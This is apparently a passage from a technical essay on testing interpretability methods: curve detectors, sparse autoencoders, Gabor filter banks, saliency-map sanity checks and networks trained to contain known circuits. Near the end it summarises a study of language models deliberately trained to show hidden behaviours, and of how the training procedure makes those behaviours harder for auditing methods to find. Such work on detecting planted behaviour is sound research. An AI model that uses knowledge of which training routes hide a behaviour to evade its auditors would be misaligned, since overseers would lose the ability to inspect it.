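Even those weights need some interpretation. The curve detectors sit in a branch where a 1×1 convolution compresses the channels, followed by a ReLU and a 5×5 convolution that produces the output. Olah's team multiplied the two sets of weights to get a single connection from each earlier unit to each curve detector, and they acknowledge that this ignores the ReLU. Suppose a unit in the compressed layer computes a − 2b and the curve detector gives it a weight of 3. When a and b are both 1, the multiplied weights give a contribution of −3,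 but in the network the ReLU turns −1 into 0, so the contribution is 0. An inhibitory connection in such a diagram may therefore have no effect on the curve detector for some images.

The trained network also has many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues did not understand. The handwritten network shows that the tuning can be approximated without reproducing each of them, but they could contribute to the trained network's tolerance of colour and texture. They could also contribute to rare responses to something other than curves, a possibility Olah and colleagues did not rule out.

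Research on pruned networks gives another reason for caution. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* extracts the connections that matter most for one output category and measures how well the resulting circuit can replace the original output unit. It reports that a median of 5% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the full network's score. The best circuits, with about 13% of the connections, reached a median of 188%. A circuit that does so much better than the full network cannot be working in quite the same way. The proposed explanation is that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, which pruning removes.

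An experimenter has to intervene in the trained network to test the mechanism directly. In Olah's example from a later layer, removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. For curves, *200 COP in MI* suggests causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that this should make no difference. If the network's behaviour changes anyway, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Nanda expected the method to be hard to adapt to images because precisely controlled inputs are harder to create.

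### Sparse autoencoders on the same layers

The descriptions so far assign a meaning to each unit, but some units are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. One unit in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah explains such units by superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature. If this is right, even a carefully compiled list of units is the wrong reference for checking a method's results on part of the layer.

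Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the five early layers to look for features that individual units do not show. The SAEs split some polysemantic units into simpler features. One of these units, a double-curve detector, split as the sparsity penalty rose. Among the SAE features, Gorton also found curve detectors that filled gaps left by the known ones.

A small example shows why the penalty affects splitting. Suppose a double-curve unit D fires for curves at two orientations, while unit A fires only for the first and unit B only for the second. A curve at the first orientation activates D and A with strengths of either 1.2 and 0.8 or 0.8 and 1.2. A curve at the second orientation activates D and B with the same pairs of strengths. We compare two dictionaries. The first has one element per unit. The second has one element per orientation, each an equal mixture of D and the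 unit that fires only for that orientation. The table gives the SAE loss for each dictionary, using the coefficients that minimize it.

| Penalty λ | Loss, one element per unit | Loss, one element per orientation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.195 | 0.219 |
| 0.2 | 0.380 | 0.353 |

The first dictionary can reproduce the exact strengths but needs two active elements, while the second needs only one but misses some of the variation. The first has the lower loss up to a penalty of about 0.15, and above that the second does. At these higher penalties, the double-curve unit no longer has its own element, and its activity is divided between the two orientations.

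The experimenter chooses the penalty, so a unit splitting at some penalty is not enough to show that it was polysemantic. In this example, the variation in strength that the second dictionary discards could be noise, or later layers could use it. Part of the evidence for splitting a double-curve unit comes from outside the SAE. The unit prefers two different orientations, and other units respond to each one alone.

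### Whether a filled gap confirms the method

The new curve detectors are the more striking result. The older tuning plots had gaps at some orientations, but there was reason to expect detectors there, because the other orientations had them and a later layer that assembles circles would need curves at every orientation. The method could have found nothing in the gaps, so it appears to have passed a test by finding features there, even though nobody designed the test.

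But an SAE might fill a gap even if the layer had no separate feature for it. Suppose two curve units have bell-shaped tuning with a standard deviation of 35° and preferred orientations 60° apart. The table shows their responses to curves at three orientations, and the dot product of those responses with an element that weights both units equally.

| Orientation of the curve | First unit | Second unit | Dot product with the equal mixture |
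|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| 30° | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 60° | 0.23 | 1 | 0.87 |

With a threshold at 0.87, the mixed element responds only to curves between 0° and 60°, and most strongly at 30°. It also makes the code sparser, because describing the 30° curve with one element per unit takes coefficients that add up to 1.39, while the mixed element needs a single coefficient of 0.98. An SAE with spare elements can therefore lower its loss by adding a curve detector in the middle of the gap. The new element would have a clean tuning curve, although the layer contains only two overlapping units.

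The example depends on how wide the tuning is. If the standard deviation were 25°, the dot product would be larger at 0° and 60° than at 30°, and a threshold could not pick out 30° alone. An experimenter could therefore use the measured tuning of the known detectors to calculate whether they overlap enough to produce the new ones.

It would also help to know where else the SAE adds curve features. If it adds them between all neighbouring detectors, the gap may be filled only because a larger dictionary divides orientation more finely. If it adds them mainly in the gaps, so that the full set becomes evenly spaced, overlap alone is a less likely explanation.

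Expectation also affects how people read the result. A curve feature in the gap looks like a missing detector that the method has found. If the SAE had returned none, researchers could have concluded that InceptionV1 has no detector there, without counting the result against the method. The filled gap is therefore weaker support for the method than recovering a planted filter would be.

Measuring how later layers respond would make the test stricter. An experimenter could subtract the new feature from the activations of mixed3b and check whether circle and spiral units respond less to curves at that orientation. As a control, they could subtract an equally large random mixture of the same units. If subtracting the feature reduces the responses more than subtracting the random mixture does, that would show that later units depend more on the feature's direction than on a random one.

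The handwritten network can be used to test an SAE against a known answer because its builders know every weight. They could delete the detector for one orientation and train an SAE on the remaining detectors. If a curve feature still appeared at the deleted orientation, it would have to come from the overlap between the neighbouring detectors. The builders could then add the missing detector back in superposition, as a combination of several units, and see whether the SAE's output changes.

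## What a pass or a failure shows

A method that recovers the filters of a Gabor bank has found this kind of structure in activations from those images, as measured by the chosen score. This alone does not show that the method would also work on a trained network. That inference is weaker the more often methods that fail on trained networks pass the same test.

Suppose methods that work on trained layers pass the bank test 90% of the time, and methods that don't work there pass 80% of the time because the test is easy. A pass then multiplies the odds that a method works by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, and a failure divides them by 2. If stricter controls lower the pass rate of the methods that don't work to 10%, a pass multiplies the odds by 9 and a failure divides them by 9.

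A failure counts against a method only if the bank meets the method's assumptions or trained layers break the same ones. For example, ICA cannot separate Gaussian sources, so it will fail on a linear bank that receives Gaussian noise. That failure is relevant only if trained layers would cause the same problem. The scoring can also hide a correct result, as cosine similarity may have done with NMF.

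### The case for the test

A Gabor bank needs little computation or memory. The 28 filters of Dey and colleagues have 1,372 distinct weights, which a short formula supplies without training. A million activation vectors from the bank take up about 112 megabytes, which fits on a laptop. The correct answer is also known exactly, so an experimenter can measure an error in degrees instead of arguing about what a unit detects.

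Other benchmarks use the same reasoning. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs synthetic datasets with handcrafted networks that have perfect accuracy to test methods that score the importance of each input. Its stated aim is to provide a controlled environment rather than to reproduce real-world conditions.

Testing methods against known answers can also rule some out early. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue in *INTERPBENCH* that a method that cannot find the right answer in their very small networks will not give faithful results in the largest language models. This assumes that the small system is easier in every respect. PCA missed angle on the Gabor bank but then found it in InceptionV1, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. A failure is a better reason to drop a method if the failure is large and recurs across banks of different designs.

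### Edges that come from the images

Photographs contain edges, and ICA finds them in raw image patches without any network. So a method can return oriented edges from a filter bank's activations without extracting anything specific to the bank.

For ICA, which models each patch as a mixture x = As of sources s, we can show this exactly in one case. Before any ReLU, a layer with filters G computes

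Gx = (GA)s

A layer with 49 linearly independent filters of 49 weights each loses no information about the patch, so the independent sources of the activations are still s. ICA with all 49 components should then find the same sources whether the filters are Gabor functions or random numbers. The image patterns for those sources are the columns of A, which describe the photographs.

Dey and colleagues' bank is less extreme, because its 28 filters keep only part of each patch and a ReLU probably follows them. However, the attributes in its answer key (frequency, angle and phase) also describe the edges in photographs, so a method could be marked correct on angle whether it picked up the angle from the filters or from the photographs.

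### Randomising a network's weights

Researchers first studied this problem closely in attribution maps, also called saliency maps. Such a map scores each pixel of an image by its importance to the network's output for some class. Many maps outline the object convincingly, but the outline is also in the image itself.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, computed maps for a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers and computed the maps again. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change substantially. They tested Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1, and smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothes. They randomised one layer or block after another, starting at the output, until no trained weights were left, which took 17 steps in Inception v3.

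| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate at which the class score changes with each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Activations of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their average gradients | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times pixel value | Signs change, outline remains |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients summed over scaled versions of the image, times pixel value | Signs change, outline remains |
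| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Almost none |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times guided backpropagation | Almost none |

They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained, and the results were similar.

Whether a method passes can depend on how one compares two maps. For integrated gradients, the correlation between the maps' signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the absolute values remained similar, and a person could still make out the bird in the image. GradCAM passed overall, but on Inception v3 its maps changed about as little as those of guided backpropagation when measured by the structural similarity index (SSIM).

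In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about which images belong to which class. The gradient maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as relevant. The shape of the digit also remained visible with integrated gradients and gradient × input. These two methods multiply by the pixel values, which explains much of their result, because the background of a digit image is zero and so the product there is zero. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that maps computed without this multiplication looked random after label shuffling, while those computed with it kept the structure of the input.

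Adebayo and colleagues then compared the maps with the output of a plain edge detector, which uses no network or training data. Several methods produced maps that looked very similar to this output. The closest matches came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the same methods whose maps hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized.

A network with one layer is enough to show how edges can get into a map. Suppose it applies one filter at every position, followed by a ReLU, and adds up the results. Take the arbitrary weights 1, −2, 0.5 and a row of eight pixels:

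```
image       9   9   9   9   1   1   1   1
gradient    0   0   0   1  -2  0.5  0   0
```

The filter's output is negative everywhere except at the position that covers 9, 1, 1, so after the ReLU only those three pixels affect the sum. The gradient marks the edge, although nobody designed or trained the filter to detect edges. In a uniform area the ReLU is either on everywhere or off everywhere, so the gradient is constant away from the borders. It can change only where the pattern of active positions changes. A filter with only positive weights would stay active across the whole row, so its gradient would not mark the edge.

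### Why guided backpropagation returns the image

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed mathematically that guided backpropagation approximately reconstructs the input in a network with random weights. The network they analyzed had a convolutional layer with a ReLU, followed by an output layer.

Let y be a patch of the image, and let the weights of each filter w be independent Gaussian numbers. A filter is active if w · y is positive. The average of the active filters is a multiple of y, by the same argument as for the spike-triggered average, but with filters and images exchanged.

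Working back from the output, guided backpropagation removes negative values, so it adds up the active filters with weights that are positive or zero. The sum therefore points towards the patch y, and repeating this for every patch reassembles the picture. The ordinary gradient keeps both positive and negative output weights, which average to zero, so the filters cancel and leave noise.

The reconstruction needs enough filters to average out the randomness, and larger filters require more of them. Nie and colleagues used 256 random filters of 7×7 pixels in three colours at stride 2, and the image was clearly recognisable. By a rough calculation, the summed filters have a cosine similarity of about 0.4 to a single patch, but about twelve patches overlap at each pixel, which raises the similarity to about 0.8. The same calculation gives about 0.65 for greyscale images with 28 random filters,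 the number in the Gabor bank. A fully connected network did much worse, even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, because each of its filters covers the whole image.

Training changes the result somewhat. In a trained VGG-16, guided backpropagation removed much of the background, while in one with random weights it reproduced every fine detail. Nie and colleagues explain that Gabor-like first-layer filters probably block patches without edges, and that later convolutional layers block further patterns. When they kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised the fully connected layers, the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. The map also hardly depended on which class they chose to explain. When they imperceptibly altered a picture of a panda so that the network classified it as a busby (a fur hat), the gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation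 map did not.

Guided backpropagation depends on some of the weights. It shows which parts of the image pass through the convolutional layers, but not why the network prefers one class to another.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, objected to comparing maps without their signs. Integrated gradients pass the test when the comparison keeps the signs, which fits the signed correlations that Adebayo and colleagues report. The disagreement is mostly about whether a map should count as the picture a person looks at or as the numbers behind it.

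Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task can make a good method fail. For example, an image of a digit contains only the digit, so a correct map for the trained network will highlight it, and a map for a random network may too because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps can then look alike even if the method is sensitive to the weights.

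Researchers built tasks in which the correct saliency map was known and differed from the obvious outline. In one task, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and they trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended on only one of them. Guided backpropagation passed both tasks by highlighting the relevant object and ignoring the other.

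This result is consistent with Nie and colleagues' account, in which the method reconstructs the image, if training taught the convolutional layers to block patterns that never matter for the label. Otherwise, the reconstruction should show the baboon too. In the digit and shape tasks, each network had only one kind of relevant object. A harder test would put two relevant objects in one image and check whether the map moves from one to the other when the experimenter switches the class in question.

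Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised using the test to rank methods. SSIM depends on the covariance between corresponding small areas of two maps. If a method returned fresh random noise each time, the covariance would be about zero, and the method would score almost perfectly for sensitivity to the weights. The same effect improves the scores of noisy gradient maps.

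Binder and colleagues also pointed out that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, so strong activations in the lower layers usually remain influential. Suppose one group of activations is at least five times as strong as another group of the same size, and both feed into a unit with random weights. By their theorem, if the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution matches or exceeds it in at most about 6% of cases. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomising that layer can leave the output nearly the same, so a correct map should barely change either. They conclude that the randomisation test can show whether the weights affect a map at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

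In their own comparison, they blurred the regions each map rated most important and measured how the network's output changed. Guided backpropagation did much better than the gradient and integrated gradients, although it had done worse than both under randomisation. But blurring mainly removes edges, so a map might do well just because it marks edges. Scoring a plain edge detector the same way would test this.

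### Controls for a bank test

An edge could come from the filters or from the photographs, so the controls should change each one while keeping the other fixed.

For the first control, an experimenter replaces the 28 Gabor filters with 28 random ones of the same length and reruns the method on the same photographs. If judges tick frequency, angle and phase about as often as before, the ticks do not show that the method recovered the bank. Random filters also differ from Gabor filters in how similar they are to one another, so a stricter control instead shuffles the pixel positions of the Gabor weights, using the same random shuffle for every filter. The filters keep their lengths and mutual similarities but no longer have an angle. With white noise as input, the activations of the original and shuffled banks have the same distribution, so a method that uses only activations cannot distinguish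 them. With photographs, any difference must come from how the filters fit the images.

Running the method directly on raw patches shows which patterns it would find without a layer. Photographs contain edges along both diagonals, but the bank has a gap in its angles, so a method that returns both diagonals equally clearly is probably describing the photographs rather than the layer.

White noise contains no edges, so any consistent edges a method finds with noise inputs must come from the filters or the method itself. To test ICA on a bank without a ReLU, an experimenter can replace the Gaussian noise with sparse artificial images, such as a few bright spots at random positions.

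Human judges need a control too. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used a suitable design to test whether methods could reveal behaviour planted in language models. One model interpreted a method's output without access to a description of the planted behaviour, and a second model, which had the description, graded the interpretation. For a Gabor bank, one person could describe what changes in a series of images, and another could compare the description with the answer key. The series should include some from the random and rearranged banks, in mixed order.

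Testing a method on one bank gives little evidence of how often it succeeds. A method that passes on half of all banks has an even chance of passing on the first one, but only a 3% chance of passing on five out of five. With five passes from five banks, we can rule out pass rates below 55% at the usual 5% level, and with ten from ten, rates below 74%. These bounds apply to banks of the same design. Changing the ranges of angle and frequency tests whether the result holds more widely.

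The random-weights control has also exposed problems with newer methods. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with learned weights and on versions with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs reconstructed the activations about equally well, and automatic explanations of their features got similar scores. In the synthetic tests, SAEs also reconstructed data well while missing most planted directions. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks train, lists as an open problem how to separate a network's computation from the structure of its data.

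If a method scores similarly on a random network and a trained one, the score does not show whether the method found structure that came from training or from the input. Random filters preserve much of an image, and their activations can contain real, interpretable structure that came from it. The method may still have found something that training added.

### How deeper layers differ from a bank

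| | Gabor bank | Deeper layer |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the image | Linear, apart from one ReLU | Many nonlinear steps |
| Input to each unit | Pixels | Activations of other units |
| Attributes | Chosen in advance | Mostly unknown |
| Features per unit | One | Possibly more than one |

In a linear layer, every direction d in activation space corresponds to a single pixel pattern, because d · (Gx) equals (Gᵀd) · x. A researcher can view that pattern as an image. In a deeper layer, the pixels that matter for a direction change from image to image, so no single picture describes it. The weights are also hard to view, because they connect units to other units, not to pixels. Success on a Gabor filter bank therefore doesn't show whether a method works when a feature has no fixed appearance.

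On the Gabor bank, a judge can score a method by checking for frequency, angle and phase. There is no such list of attributes for a deep layer. A method may return a feature nobody has thought of, and a judge can't tell from its novelty whether it is real.

Interpreting a layer is a different problem under superposition, in which the layer represents more features than it has units. For example, two units can represent three features if each feature is a direction in the plane of their activations, at 120° from the other two: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, we take the dot product of its direction with the activations.

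| Features present | Activations | Readings of the three features |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If features rarely occur together, a ReLU removes the negative readings and the result is usually correct. When two occur together, each appears at half strength, and all three together cancel out. PCA cannot recover these three features because it returns at most two directions here. If each feature appears alone equally often, even those two directions are arbitrary, because the variance is the same in every direction. A sparse method can in principle find all three features, because the activations lie along three lines.

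The usual Gabor bank cannot test whether a method handles superposition, since every filter has its own unit. An experimenter could add superposition by multiplying the 28 rectified activations by a random matrix with 14 rows. Each new unit would mix all 28 filters, and the directions of any two filters would typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.2 to 0.3 in magnitude. The experimenter would still know the correct answer. Photographs would make the test hard because one edge activates many similar filters at once. Artificial images with one or two planted patterns would make it easier, and comparing results on the two kinds of image would show how much a method depends on sparsity.

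### Networks trained to contain a known circuit

Researchers can also train a network to implement a circuit they have specified, as Gupta and colleagues did for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Earlier benchmarks used Tracr, which converts a short program directly into a transformer's weights. The program is known exactly, but most of the weights are zero and no features are in superposition, so these transformers don't resemble trained ones.

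Gupta and colleagues instead started with ordinary trainable networks and assigned each step of the program to particular components. They then trained the networks using interchange interventions. While a network processes one input, an assigned component receives the activations it would have had for another input, and the network is trained to match the output the program would give after the same swap.

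This is not enough, because other components can also take part in the computation. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the assigned component does so correctly, but two other components add x and −x, which cancel, so the output is still right. If x is 1 and we replace the assigned component's value with its value for x = 4, the output is correctly 14. But if we make the same replacement only in the component that adds x, the output becomes 8 when it should stay 5. Gupta and colleagues' stricter training penalises such changes, so that components outside the circuit no longer affect the answer.

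Their benchmark contains 86 small networks with known circuits, and they give two kinds of evidence that the networks are realistic. On one task, the weights had nearly the same distribution as those of an ordinarily trained transformer, unlike the weights from Tracr. They also used ACDC, a circuit-finding method, to remove components at several thresholds and measured the accuracy after each removal. Across 11 tasks, the accuracy results for their networks were closer to those for ordinarily trained networks than the Tracr results were.

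The evidence is limited because each network performs one simple task and the comparison is with equally small networks. Gupta and colleagues also found that setting some components outside the circuit to zero affected the output, though they note that many researchers consider this intervention unreliable. The gradients in their networks were very small, perhaps because they had trained the networks to perfect accuracy. This could put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they would not have elsewhere.

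The benchmark separated methods that earlier comparisons could not. On 16 networks, ACDC did better than Subnetwork Probing, a gradient-based method (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing score about 74% of the time. Edge attribution patching, another gradient-based method, did poorly in its basic form, but a version with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Small gradients therefore do not make every gradient-based method fail. The comparison excluded SAEs because the networks have too few features to show superposition.

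An experimenter could train image networks the same way. They could specify that several Gabor channels feed a complex unit, which determines the label, and then use interventions to train a convolutional network to compute the label this way. In Yona and Greenfeld's image tasks, the experimenter already knows which object matters. Training with interventions would also determine which units compute the answer.

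### Whether synthetic results predict real ones

Measuring how well a synthetic test predicts success on trained networks requires knowing the correct answer for those networks. No one has that answer, so the evidence is indirect.

Szablewski and colleagues studied a related question in language models. Researchers often test interpretability methods on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to show an unusual behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues trained models to show one of three harmless behaviours, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training procedures and two base models, and adjusted the training so that versions with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Then they measured how easily four methods could reveal the behaviour.

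In most cases, the training procedure substantially changed how hard the behaviour was to find, and which procedures made it hardest to find varied with the behaviour, the base model and the method. Mixing the behaviour into the model's original training data, which is more realistic than adding it afterwards, often made it harder to find. It was usually much harder still to find when the model had learned it by imitating another model's answers. A high score on one set of model organisms may therefore reflect how the researchers planted the behaviour more than how well the method works.

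This problem should be smaller for a first layer of Gabor filters. Two language models can show the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms, but a first layer's activations depend only on its weights and the input image, whether the weights were computed or trained. A computed bank can therefore differ from a trained layer only in its filters, for example in their irregular residuals, colour units and range of angles. An experimenter can add these differences to the bank one at a time and see which ones change a method's score. The results for language models are more relevant to deeper layers, where several mechanisms can produce similar responses.

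The only direct comparison on the Gabor bank is between PCA and ICA. ICA did better both on the bank and on the first two layers of InceptionV1, but two unrelated tests would rank two methods in the same order half the time. They would rank five methods in the same order only once in 120 times, so comparing more methods would be much more informative. The tests on trained networks could use image networks with planted circuits, where the answers are known, as well as InceptionV1, where the reference description may be wrong.
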